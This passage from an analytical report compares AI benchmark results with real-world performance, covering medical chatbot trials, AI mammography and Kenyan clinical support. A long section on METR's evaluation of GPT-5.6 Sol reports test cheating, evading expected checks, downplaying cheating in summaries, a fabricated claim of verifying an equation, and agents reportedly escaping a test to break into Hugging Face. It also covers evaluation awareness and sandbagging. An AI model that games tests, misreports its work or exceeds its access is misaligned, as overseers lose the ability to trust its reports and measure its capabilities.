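The participants were reading about an illness they did not have. A real patient could answer further questions about the pain and would have a stronger reason to get the decision right, but might also be frightened or confused. Real patients could therefore do better or worse than the participants.

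### Simulated patients

Testing with people is slow and expensive, so developers often use a second language model to play the user. Bean and colleagues tried this with their own scenarios. They told a model to act as a patient with no medical knowledge and to describe the symptoms in everyday language without inventing new ones. This simulated patient consulted one of the three chatbots and answered the same two questions as the human participants. The researchers ran ten conversations for each combination of scenario and chatbot, or 300 in all.

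The simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time, reproducing more than half of the fall in naming conditions. They chose the right response 57% of the time, about the same as the 56% the models averaged alone, so they reproduced none of the fall in choosing a response.

The simulation also did not show which scenarios people would find difficult. When human scores were regressed on simulated scores, the coefficients were between 0.20 and 0.33 for choosing a response, and close to zero or slightly negative for naming conditions. A coefficient of 0.33 means that if simulated patients did 30 points better on one scenario than on another, people did only about 10 points better. These estimates are rough because they use ten scenarios per model, but they give a developer little reason to rely on the simulation.

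The simulated patients' choices also varied much less than those of real people given the same scenarios. In 26 of the 30 combinations of scenario and chatbot, either all ten simulated patients chose the right response or all ten chose a wrong one.

Simulated users make AI tests too easy outside medicine as well. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on the 165 tasks of τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents. The simulated customers were too cooperative, wrote in too uniform a style, and rarely showed realistic frustration or ambiguity, so agents succeeded more often with them than with people. The simulated customers also gave more favourable feedback than people did.

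A simulated conversation can look realistic on its own, but *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) argues that judging conversations one at a time can miss patterns that appear only across many. It compares simulated and real users on the same tasks, using about 1,000 real conversations from 16 fields, and finds that simulation may make chatbots look better than they are.

Simulation can still find faults before patients do. *SIM-UT* (2026) describes simulated users for testing medical chatbots in Kenya, South Africa and India. The researchers based these users on real conversations, and local teams checked them. The tests reduced the number of failures reaching real users, but the researchers recommend monitoring the chatbots after deployment too. In one Kenyan case, a chatbot sent a patient with vaginal bleeding to a clinician for review instead of to emergency care. The evaluators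 scored the referral as one level too low, while the clinical lead called it a miss, a disagreement that more realistic simulated patients would not have settled.

### Tests of newer chatbots

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and current models are far more capable. They expected newer models to do better on medical benchmarks but did not know whether people using them would do better too. The later tests of medical chatbots described here used written cases or questions instead of human users, so they don't show whether people do better with newer models.

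OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, in January 2026. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* tested it on 60 cases, each in 16 variations. In 52% of the emergencies, it recommended less urgent care than the patient needed. The emergencies it underestimated included diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. Clinicians wrote the cases, so confused users did not cause these errors.

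The chatbot was also more likely to suggest less urgent care if the patient played down the symptoms or mentioned family or friends who did, according to TechTarget's *First study of ChatGPT Health questions triage efficacy*. Real patients often do this, so a test with only plainly stated cases may overstate how safe the chatbot is.

*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested three models on questions that patients might ask about breathing problems, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did best. All three gave many accurate and safe answers but also made major safety errors, particularly in acute cases. A new trial with real users might find that better models have closed much of the gap seen in 2024, especially if those models ask better questions.

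### An AI reader in Swedish breast screening

In Sweden's national screening programme, two radiologists normally examine each mammogram (breast X-ray). *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) compared this with a system in which AI decides whether one or two radiologists read each image and helps them look for signs of cancer. The trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to one method or the other between April 2021 and December 2022.

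Radiologists with AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for the standard method. The totals include cancers found at screening and "interval cancers", which doctors diagnose before the next screening is due or within two years of the last one. Both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer, so false alarms did not increase. AI also reduced the radiologists' workload.

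The trial's main purpose was to check that screening with AI did not miss more cancers. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it, a ratio of 0.88 with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had decided in advance to accept an increase of up to 20%, and the upper end of the interval is an 18% increase, so the trial met their standard. The result doesn't show that AI reduced interval cancers, because the confidence interval includes 1.

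These rates imply that radiologists found about 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women at screening with AI and about 5.0 without. But there were only 0.2 fewer interval cancers per 1,000 with AI, so most of the 1.4 additional cancers would probably not have come to light before the next screening. Finding them early may save lives, or some may have grown too slowly to do harm. It is somewhat reassuring that the improvement was in invasive cancers and not in those still confined to where they began.

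*Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women that found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance, so at that stage the researchers could say only that detection had not fallen.

Gommers and colleagues compared two ways of screening, and their trial showed that the software was useful in the clinic when its intended users applied it to ordinary patients. They didn't compare its accuracy there with its accuracy in the laboratory, so the trial can't show whether it became less accurate in use.

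### The same model in Kenyan clinics

GPT-4o, one of the models in the Oxford study, also powered AI Consult, a medical tool used at Penda Health in Kenya. Penda runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, where most patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's internship. AI Consult checks the clinicians' notes during a visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal. Clinicians can ignore a yellow signal but must acknowledge a red one before they continue, and they still make every decision.

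*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) reports on a study of 39,849 visits to 15 Penda clinics in early 2025. Penda randomly gave about half of the clinicians in each clinic access to AI Consult. Doctors who didn't know which clinicians had access then reviewed the notes from a sample of 5,666 visits. In the main part of the study, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, which means one fewer visit with a diagnostic error for every 18 visits and one fewer with a treatment error for every 14.

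Penda had to change the tool a great deal to reach that result. Clinicians had to click a button to use the first version, and they clicked it in only about 60% of visits. The next version checked the notes automatically each time the clinician finished an important part of the record. Its designers had considered running the check when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back.

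In real use, the tool's answers also arrived too slowly to help when many clinicians used it at once, a fault that had not appeared in testing. Engineers rewrote the software so that the average response took less than three seconds. Penda had also chosen GPT-4o over models that reason for longer because a quick answer was more useful in a consultation.

In the first month, diagnostic and treatment errors fell by only 6% and 4%, and neither reduction was statistically significant. Clinicians with the tool left red warnings unresolved almost as often as those who couldn't see them. Penda then coached clinicians, appointed enthusiastic colleagues to help them, and showed them how they compared with their peers. Among clinicians with the tool, the share of visits ending with an unresolved red warning fell to 20%, compared with 40% in the group without it. The coaching probably explains much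 of the improvement, but the software had also become faster and the clinicians had gained more practice.

The reviewers saw only the notes, so some of the improvement may reflect better record-keeping rather than better care. Pairs of doctors reviewing the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error. When GPT-4.1 rather than doctors graded the visits, the measured reduction in treatment errors was 22% instead of 13%. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

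### Better decisions, but no clear benefit to patients

Eight days later, 3.8% of patients whose clinicians had AI Consult said they weren't feeling better, against 4.3% of the other patients, but the difference was not statistically significant. In April 2025, a few days after that study ended, researchers began a trial of AI Consult with patients' health as its main measure. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial, which enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 Penda clinics. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool.

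Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. Some clinics had very different numbers of patients in the two groups. After adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians, the researchers estimated that the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The trial therefore did not show a benefit to patients, though a modest one remains possible.

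Expert reviewers, who again judged the notes, were still more likely to find diagnoses and treatment plans appropriate when clinicians had the tool. But many primary care patients recover whatever the clinician does, as the researcher Alastair Denniston points out in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. With so few failures to prevent, a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference, according to NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*.

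Clinicians also left much of the advice unused. The experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated the model's advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 92%. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The experts thought the clinician's choice was justified in only 28% of cases. Agweyu and colleagues offered no extra incentives to use the tool because they wanted to measure its effect in routine care. More coaching might have improved the results, but a health service would also have to pay for it.

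### The user as part of the system

In all of these studies, the researchers tested a system made up of a model and its users. The table compares their roles.

| Setting | Who or what supplies the information | Who acts on the output | How closely the product fits the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK public | A layperson, who may leave out symptoms | The same layperson | A general chatbot |
| Swedish screening | An X-ray image | A trained radiologist | Built into the screening process |
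| Kenyan clinics | A clinician's notes | The same clinician | Built into the medical record and adjusted over months |

A chatbot for the public has the least favourable conditions in every column, so these studies can't show which condition matters most. GPT-4o appears in two of the three settings, but the tasks and measures were different, so it would be wrong to attribute the whole difference in results to the users.

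Professional training isn't enough by itself. Bean and colleagues cite an earlier study in which doctors with a language model were only marginally better at diagnosis than doctors without one, and both groups did worse than the model alone. Building the product into a hospital's systems isn't enough either. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (Mondal and Bhardwaj, 2026) gives the example of a widely used program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program did well in its developer's own validation but missed 67% of cases in use.

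Users are part of an AI system's operational load, and they can raise its performance as well as lower it. A patient who leaves out a symptom makes the model's task harder, while a clinician can examine the patient and find something missing from the written case. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi, told NPR about a four-month-old boy who seemed to have a cold. AI Consult flagged the high heart rate in his record and suggested checking his heart. Njeri, who would otherwise have sent him home, listened with a stethoscope and heard a murmur, which the model could not have done. Njeri referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect.

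## When the model exploits the test: METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol

An AI system can also get a high score without doing the task. METR usually finds some runs like this and re-scores them before it publishes a time horizon. In June 2026, it found so many while evaluating GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's flagship model, that the result depended mainly on how it scored those runs.

### What METR tested

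OpenAI gave METR access to the finished model and to a "railfree" version, apparently one with fewer safety restrictions. METR could also read the model's raw chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before acting. OpenAI supplied updated answers to a risk questionnaire and a guide to help outside testers set up its Codex coding agent. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published account. METR says it changed none of its conclusions because of their review, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusions that relied on confidential information.

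METR ran GPT-5.6 Sol on Time Horizon 1.1, its enlarged suite of software tasks. METR counts a run as cheating if the model raises its score by exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy the task forbids. In some runs of one task, Sol obtained information about the hidden tests, and in another task it obtained hidden code that showed the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had run with the same scaffold, though it thinks the wording of prompts and tasks also affects the rate.

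### Three ways to count the same runs

METR calculated Sol's 50% time horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard rule) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | about 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. If horizons double every seven months, as Kwa and colleagues found, this gap equals more than two and a half years of progress. The top of the widest interval, 11,400 hours, is over five years of full-time work.

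Counting the runs as failures assumes that the model would have failed every time without the exploit. This probably makes the time horizon too short, because a model that can find a shortcut may also be able to do some of the work. Counting them as successes assumes that it would have succeeded every time, which is almost certainly too generous when the model has skipped the difficult part.

Leaving out the runs with exploits assumes that the model would otherwise have succeeded in them as often as it did in the others. If it mainly turns to exploits when it is stuck, leaving them out removes the hardest runs and makes the estimated horizon too long. The exclusion also left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that reveal most about a strong model, which is why the interval is so wide.

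Suppose a model attempts ten eight-hour tasks. It completes four properly, fails two and exploits a flaw in the other four. Its success rate is 40% if the exploits count as failures, 67% if they are left out and 80% if they count as successes. With the slope of the imaginary two-hour model described earlier, these rates correspond to horizons of about 5, 18 and 40 hours. If the model could have completed two of the four exploited tasks properly, the right success rate would be 60% and the right horizon about 13 hours, which none of the three methods gives.

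All three estimates also depend on METR finding the cheating. Any exploit that METR missed counts as a genuine success and raises every estimate. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives some reason to worry about missed exploits. It describes tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in which models had to aim for impossibly good results on machine-learning tasks. Sol sometimes took more sophisticated steps than its predecessor, GPT-5.5, to avoid checks it expected. It often played down or omitted the cheating in its summary for the user, while calling it cheating in its own reasoning.

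METR therefore considered none of the three figures a robust measurement. Two of them are also far above 16 hours, and METR had warned in May that its tasks were unreliable beyond that limit. METR relied instead on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. It judged that Sol was not significantly ahead of the best existing models and could not fully automate AI research. That judgement is reasonable, but it depends little on the test METR had set out to run, and some of the evidence came from the model's own developer.

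Kinniment and colleagues reported a 27-hour horizon in November. They used a newer suite, so the figure isn't directly comparable with the 270 hours for a model tested in June, but it makes that estimate even harder to believe. Harder tasks extend the range METR can measure, but METR still has to find the exploits and decide how to score them.

### What counts as cheating

Hamin and Edelman give a general definition of cheating in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, published by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards institute NIST. A model cheats when it exploits "a gap between what an evaluation task is intended to measure and its ..." and so undermines the measurement. They distinguish "solution contamination", where the model finds information that gives away the answer, from "grader gaming", where it satisfies the automated grader without doing what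 the task was meant to require.

CAISI's definition doesn't require the model to break a stated rule or to understand that it is doing anything wrong. NIST explains that only the evaluator's intent matters for the validity of a measurement. AISI's definition is closer to the everyday meaning because it covers actions outside a task's scope or against its rules, but it doesn't imply an intention to deceive either.

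CAISI searched its old records and found that models had succeeded by cheating in at least 0.3% of runs on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, and 4.8% on an internal benchmark of known software vulnerabilities. Rates that low barely affect most scores. Other testers have found much more cheating. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model it tested for cheating tried it in cybersecurity evaluations. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that there were five models, from OpenAI and Anthropic, and that GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 14.1% of runs.

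A model's cheating rate depends heavily on the test. AISI found cheating attempts in 12% of Sol's runs, compared with 15% for its predecessor, GPT-5.5, yet Sol's rate in METR's evaluation was the highest METR had seen. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published results from 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives rates from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 tied at 4.1%, according to *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (InternetUA, 2026). But *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports about 10% for Fable and 30% for Opus on another benchmark. Evaluators therefore couldn't use one of these rates to correct a score from a different test.

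Evidence is mixed on whether more capable models cheat more. NIST cites an experiment in which they generally did, using impossible versions of common benchmarks. AISI found no clear trend and suspects that the details of training matter as much as capability. OpenAI attributes Sol's behaviour partly to training meant to make it more persistent, which can lead it to keep pursuing a task by means the evaluators didn't intend.

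### Signs that a model recognises a test

A model can exploit a badly designed task without recognising that it is being tested. Testers usually look for signs of this recognition, called evaluation awareness, in the model's chain of thought. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found such signs in 16% of samples from Sol, compared with 43% from a version of GPT-5.5. AISI found them in 3.2% of Sol's runs when it tested whether the model would sabotage safety research unprompted, and in 9% of runs where sabotage had already begun.

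Apollo warned that the fall from 43% to 16% could mean either that Sol recognises tests less often or that it recognises them without writing it down. METR had found Sol's open misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, because OpenAI had caught and reported it and would probably catch something worse. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* questioned that reassurance in light of Apollo's result. METR had also said it could become more worried if future models seemed to misbehave much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection.

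OpenAI also measured how often Sol reasoned about how it would be graded, rewarded or monitored, which the company calls "metagaming". This was extremely rare when Sol continued users' past conversations with GPT-5.5. It was much more common in some evaluations, particularly those with impossible coding tasks, which suggests that some tests contain cues that ordinary use lacks.

Recognising a test matters for a capability evaluation if it changes the score. A model could "sandbag", or deliberately do badly to hide what it can do. When Apollo gave Sol an incentive to answer questions wrongly, Sol's accuracy didn't drop. In a separate sandbagging test, Sol was completely wrong about the test's purpose in about 70% of samples. So there is no good evidence that recognising tests lowered Sol's capability scores, though Apollo's test covers only one kind of incentive.

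A later experiment suggests that a model's awareness of being tested can change how it gets its score. In November 2026, peralice took a task on which Anthropic's models often cheated and added a sentence saying the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. If a grader had counted the shortcuts as successes, the added sentence could have lowered Fable 5.2's score by up to 27 percentage points without any change in its ability.

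peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative. The test used a single environment and the sentence that had seemed most likely to matter, and telling a model about a test may not have the same effect as letting it work this out. Fable 5.2 also exploited a flaw in an ordinary benchmark task, so it hadn't stopped cheating in general. But if the result holds up, a model could look more trustworthy in a recognisable test than it is in use.

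### The Volkswagen comparison

Engineers can choose favourable conditions for testing an F-35B in a hover pit, but the aircraft produces the same thrust whether or not anyone is measuring it. The comparison's first premise is that the demonstration was real, and Sol's exploits make that premise false. Evaluation awareness causes a different problem, because the test itself becomes a condition that affects performance. Testers could make a trial of the aircraft realistic by adding the right weight and heat, but with an AI model they may also have to remove anything that distinguishes the test from real work.

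Volkswagen's diesel cars are a closer comparison. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused the company of installing software that detected emissions tests from signs such as steering wheel position, speed and how long the engine had been running. The software turned the emission controls fully on during a test and made them less effective on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The laboratory readings were accurate but useless for predicting pollution on the road.

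Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the discrepancy by driving the cars on ordinary roads with measuring equipment on board. OpenAI's use of real conversations is similar, since they give the model few signs that it is being tested.

The comparison fails on intent, however. Volkswagen's engineers added the behaviour deliberately to get cars past a regulator. Nothing in METR's or OpenAI's account suggests that anyone designed Sol to cheat. NIST describes how models can learn such behaviour in reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for success, when a training task has a loophole that earns the reward. A developer may therefore not know that the behaviour exists or what triggers it. An investigator can't find it by reading code, as one could with a car's software, because no line of code in a language model sets out the rule.

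Volkswagen's software is also closer to Fable 5.2's response to the added sentence than to Sol's cheating. The cars performed well in the test and badly on the road, whereas Sol cheated in the test and sometimes in use as well. OpenAI saw rare cases of it cheating on tasks and fabricating research results while the company's own staff were using it.

### Whether an exploit shows skill

Exploiting a test can itself be evidence of ability. To find a weakness in unfamiliar software, a model may have to read code, form a theory about how it works and try several approaches, all of which are useful in programming and security work. According to InternetUA, a group of OpenAI agents escaped from a controlled test in July 2026 and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, to look for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation. Anyone assessing whether those agents could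 be dangerous would learn more from the break-in than from their score.

Some cheating on tests would be good practice elsewhere. Hamin and Edelman found models solving SWE-bench Verified problems by consulting newer versions of a project's code, which already contained the fix. An engineer with a real bug should check for a fix in newer versions too. This is cheating only because the benchmark is supposed to measure whether the model can write the fix itself, an ability that matters when no fix exists yet.

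An exploit can also be much easier than the task it replaces. On CAISI's benchmark of software vulnerabilities, some models crashed the target server by overloading it instead of using the intended vulnerability. Crashing a server doesn't show that a model could have broken into it. Looking up an answer online shows even less, yet it can raise a score a lot. NIST reports that when Scale AI, a company that also tests models, blocked access to the site hosting many benchmarks, performance fell by about 15%.

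Most ordinary work has no hidden answer to find, so a model's skill at finding one is weak evidence of whether it could design a new database or work out why a customer's data is wrong. That skill may still predict how the model will respond to workplace checks, such as automated tests or a manager who reads only the summary. If the model can pass those checks without doing the work, its usable capability is lower than it looks, and someone has to spend time checking the work itself.

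Asking the model whether it cheated is a poor substitute for that check. AISI found that models didn't consistently admit to attempted cheating when questioned, and described the cheating as wrong less than half the time. In one case from OpenAI's internal use, Sol edited a research draft to say that it had computed and verified an equation, knowing it had not. When someone challenged the claim, Sol found that the script had been given the known answer and that the calculation had never produced it.

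## When tests understate what a system can do

Cheating makes a score too high, but other features of a test can make it too low. The F-35B comparison doesn't allow for this, because its fourth premise is that more load always lowers performance. That is true of fuel and bombs, but an AI system's operational load also includes things that can help it, such as a company's records, better tools and a bigger budget. If this help outweighs the difficulties of real work, the system will do more in use than it did in the test.

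The most serious objection to the comparison is that tests can also understate what a system can do. The F-35B partly supports this objection because it can carry far more after a short takeoff run than its vertical takeoff suggests. Planners know this in advance, but people keep finding better ways to use an AI model after its release. Under-elicitation means testing a model in a way that fails to bring out what it can do. Even a careful tester can use only the methods that exist at the time, so a fair score can become too low a year later although the model hasn't changed.

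### Raising performance after release

In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) cite an Epoch AI analysis in which better scaffolds raised leading models' performance on SWE-bench by as much as 20%. They add that developers now train their models to work well in their own closed scaffolds, so a model that does poorly in an open scaffold may not do poorly in the product that customers buy.

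METR's time horizons seem to be less sensitive to the choice of scaffold. In April 2026, the blog post *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argued that METR was underestimating the best systems because it didn't test models inside Claude Code or Codex. The post was then corrected, because METR had tested both and found no significant difference from its own scaffold. Commenters were surprised, since other benchmarks show large differences between scaffolds. METR may already have had a good scaffold.

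A low spending limit can also make a system look less capable than it is. On *CyberGym-E2E* (2026), a cybersecurity benchmark, doubling the limit from $5 to $10 raised Claude Opus 4.5's success rate from 11.0% to 19.2%. Opus cost more per token than the other models, and more than half of its runs had hit the cost limit. It did poorly on small budgets but could achieve the best results on large ones, so the limit affected which model looked strongest.

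In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at the UK's AISI tested larger token budgets on a wider range of work. They ran six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five benchmarks in software, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge. Each run could use 5 to 30 million tokens, which is ten to a thousand times the usual limits. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, they raised the limit from the usual 64,000 tokens to 5 million. When a run's history grew too long, the model replaced the older part with a summary and continued.

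The extra tokens helped substantially on Humanity's Last Exam, research-level mathematics, command-line tasks and AISI's earlier cybersecurity tests, but less on some other benchmarks. Newer models usually scored higher than older ones when both had large budgets, so a test with a small fixed budget may understate each new model's ability by more. The mathematics result comes from only 12 problems, but the general pattern is a good reason to report a score for each budget instead of a single score.

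McFadyen and colleagues also let the models submit up to 999 answers in a run, which improved performance on every benchmark. In some runs, they told the model after each submission whether it was right. This feedback helped most on Humanity's Last Exam and on SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark related to SWE-bench, where the model could use it to keep searching. In *CyberGym-E2E*, agents that had failed a task restarted with a fresh memory and some lessons from the failed run, and their success rate rose by 5 to 7 percentage points. To get these gains in practice, a user needs a way to tell when an attempt has failed.

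None of these methods changes the model. Further training could add to the gains, particularly for open-weight models, which anyone with enough computing power can retrain. The size of this effect is much less certain because comparable measurements for recent models are hard to find. McFadyen and colleagues deliberately used simple, general methods and describe their results as a lower bound on what such methods can bring out.

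### When extra budget does little

Some systems fail for reasons that a larger budget can't fix. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents had 5 million tokens to build cheap tools for very large workloads. Of the 60 runs, 21 hit the limit. When the researchers repeated those 21 without it, some of the agents did much better. In the other 39 runs, the agent stopped because it had decided it was finished.

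One of those agents opened its input file, but the display showed only the first 49 lines and a warning that the rest had been cut off. Despite the warning, the agent answered only 49 of the millions of items and marked the task complete with about 99% of its budget unused, so a larger budget would not have helped.

Results from Cybench, the set of hacking challenges, differ between studies. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that success rose with spending, while *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) found that a much larger token budget barely helped one model. That model may have been too weak to use the extra tokens, which would fit AISI's finding that newer models gain more from them.

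A system that uses more tokens also doesn't necessarily score higher. On BOTS v1, the second security benchmark in *Beyond Success Rate*, Claude Opus 4.8 got the highest score with roughly a tenth of the tokens that agents running DeepSeek's models used.

### What the 82% figure means

Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2026) make a far larger claim in the subtitle of *The Capability Frontier*, "Benchmarks Miss 82% of Model Performance". They ran 21 models ten times each on 16 benchmarks, ranging from short programming exercises to medical calculations. They then calculated how well a user could do by always choosing the best model and the best of its answers.

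| Who answers, and what counts | Average accuracy | Average cut in errors | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each benchmark's best single model, one try | 82.4% | – | 17 cents |
| The most suitable model for each question, one try | 88.8% | 54% | 8 cents |
| All 21 models, one try each, any right answer counts | 91.7% | 66% | 93 cents |
| All 21 models, ten tries each, any right answer counts | 95.2% | 82% | $9.34 |

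The 82% is therefore a reduction in errors. Average accuracy rose by about 13 percentage points, a large improvement but not what most people would understand from the subtitle.

The averaging also makes the figure larger. Fowler and colleagues calculated the cut in errors for each benchmark and then averaged the 16 results, so small gains near the top of the scale count heavily. On one set of Python exercises, accuracy rose from 97.4% to 100%, which counts as a 100% cut. On a harder programming benchmark, it rose from 35.8% to 77.5%, a much larger gain that counts as only a 65% cut. Calculating the cut from the average accuracies in the table instead gives about 73%.

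The abstract describes the comparison as "at matched cost", which is fair for the 54% figure because choosing the right model for each question would cost less on average than always using the top one. It isn't true of the 82% figure, because reaching it costs about 55 times as much as using the top model. On 14 of the 16 benchmarks, the increase was greater.

Fowler and colleagues got the 54% figure by using each model's ten tries at a question to estimate its chance of answering correctly, then picking the model with the best chance. A model that got lucky in its ten tries would look better than it is, so they corrected for this, which lowered the average accuracy by 0.6 points. The correction addresses an error in earlier studies of the same kind.

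For the 82% figure, a question counted as solved if any answer from any model was right. Each of the 21 models had ten tries, so every question had 210 answers. If each answer independently had only a 2% chance of being right, at least one of the 210 would be right 98.6% of the time.

GPQA Diamond, one of the 16 benchmarks, is an extreme case because its science questions have four options each. If all 21 models guessed at random, at least one would answer a given question correctly 99.8% of the time. Fowler and colleagues report 100% on this benchmark with one try per model. The best single model scored 94%, which is clear evidence that models can answer many science questions, and the 100% adds almost nothing to it.

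### Whether a user could get the gain

Fowler and colleagues state that they assume a perfect judge that costs nothing, but someone with a real question has no answer key. They acknowledge that real judges would reduce the gains, and that the Capability Frontier is not a way to deploy models. Yet elsewhere they call the missing performance "achievable today with existing models and straightforward inference-time strategies", a claim for which other research gives little support. All eleven authors list an affiliation with Martian, a company known for software that chooses between models, so they have a commercial interest in the size of the gap.

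Routing means choosing which model will answer a question before any model answers it. In *Opportunity Is Not Realizability*, Shihab, Al Ahsan and Swaqeeb (2026) measured how much of the possible gain routing captures, using eight models on four benchmarks. Perfect routing would have beaten the best single model by 9.7 to 30.7 percentage points, depending on the benchmark. The best practical router captured 7.5% to 14.4% of that gain. After allowing for luck in picking the best of eleven strategies, they couldn't show that any strategy beat using the best single model every time.

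If a router captured the same share of the 6.4 points in the table's second row, it would raise average accuracy by less than one point. This estimate is rough because Shihab and colleagues tested only small models. But *LLMRouterBench* (2026), which covers 33 models and 21 sets of questions, also found that several recent routers, including widely used commercial ones, did not reliably beat a simple baseline.

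*The Routing Plateau* (2026) offers an explanation, based on 21 routing methods that levelled off at about the same accuracy. Routers can learn that one model is generally better than another, but they struggle to predict which will succeed on a particular hard question. More training data, larger encoders (the part of the router that reads the question) and fuller training added only 1.24 points on average. Letting a model start the task before choosing which one to use might help more, because some difficulties appear only during the work.

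A user can also collect many answers and try to pick out a right one, which needs a good judge. Suppose the judge accepts every right answer and also a share f of the wrong ones, and the user keeps trying until it accepts something. If each try is right with probability p, the accepted answer is right with probability

p / (p + (1 − p)f)

If the judge accepts 5% of wrong answers (f = 5%), then 69% of accepted answers are correct for a model that is right on 10% of its tries, and 29% for a model that is right on 2%. More tries don't improve these figures, because the judge may also accept a new answer that is wrong. Hard questions, where extra tries should be most useful, therefore need the most accurate judge.

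Programmers are better placed than most users because they can run tests on the code. But the METR study of SWE-bench patches found that around four in ten patches that passed the tests would fail review, even after allowing for strict reviewers. A programmer who kept generating patches until one passed could easily end up with one that would fail review. The Capability Frontier shows that models fail on different questions and that many wrong answers come from systems that could have given the right one, but not that today's users could avoid 82% of their errors.

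### Faults that lower or raise a score

Faults in the test can also cause under-elicitation. Kirgis and colleagues argue that testers need to read an agent's logs, the records of what it saw and did at each step, to find out why it passed or failed. They read hundreds of logs and compared their findings with reports from other testers.

| Cause | What happened | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
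| Missing tools | A cybersecurity test lacked some Python packages | Installing them raised performance by 10% |
| Conflicting prompts | A benchmark told agents to abstain, while the scaffold told them to return as much as possible | Too low |
| Rigid scoring | CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing scientific results, accepted too narrow a range of numbers | 17% too low for Claude Opus 4.5 |
| A scoring bug | METR's HCAST tasks were marked wrongly | 16% too low for Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
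| Refusals | AISI found models declining or abandoning cybersecurity tasks | Too low |
| Shortcuts | Agents found answers online or in later versions of the code | Too high |

In many evaluations, errors in using tools accounted for half or more of the failed tasks. Tests can also go out of date. Over half the tasks in Online Mind2Web, a test of using websites, changed within a year.

The researchers' own case study covers the airline part of τ-bench, in which an agent deals with a simulated customer while following the airline's written policy. They searched the results of 13 models for tasks that almost every agent failed, especially those on which stronger agents did worse. They found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks. Nine had expected answers that contradicted the policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or the grading. One tool for upgrading a passenger's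 cabin changed the price but not the cabin.

The agents succeeded in all five attempts on an average of 20.8% of the 50 tasks. Excluding the faulty tasks raised that average to 40.0%. This implies that the agents almost never succeeded five times in a row on the faulty tasks, as one would expect if success was close to impossible.

Kirgis and colleagues conclude that the benchmark missed about half of the agents' capability, which is probably a little too strong. They looked only for failures that should have counted as successes, so their corrections could only raise the scores. Tasks that passed bad work would have stayed in the benchmark. Reviewers also disagree about which tasks are faulty. An earlier review by Amazon flagged 24 tasks, including 20 of the 25 that Kirgis and colleagues removed, and the two language models they used flagged 35 and 33. Still, a benchmark can't give a reliable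 score if careful reviewers reject nearly half its tasks.

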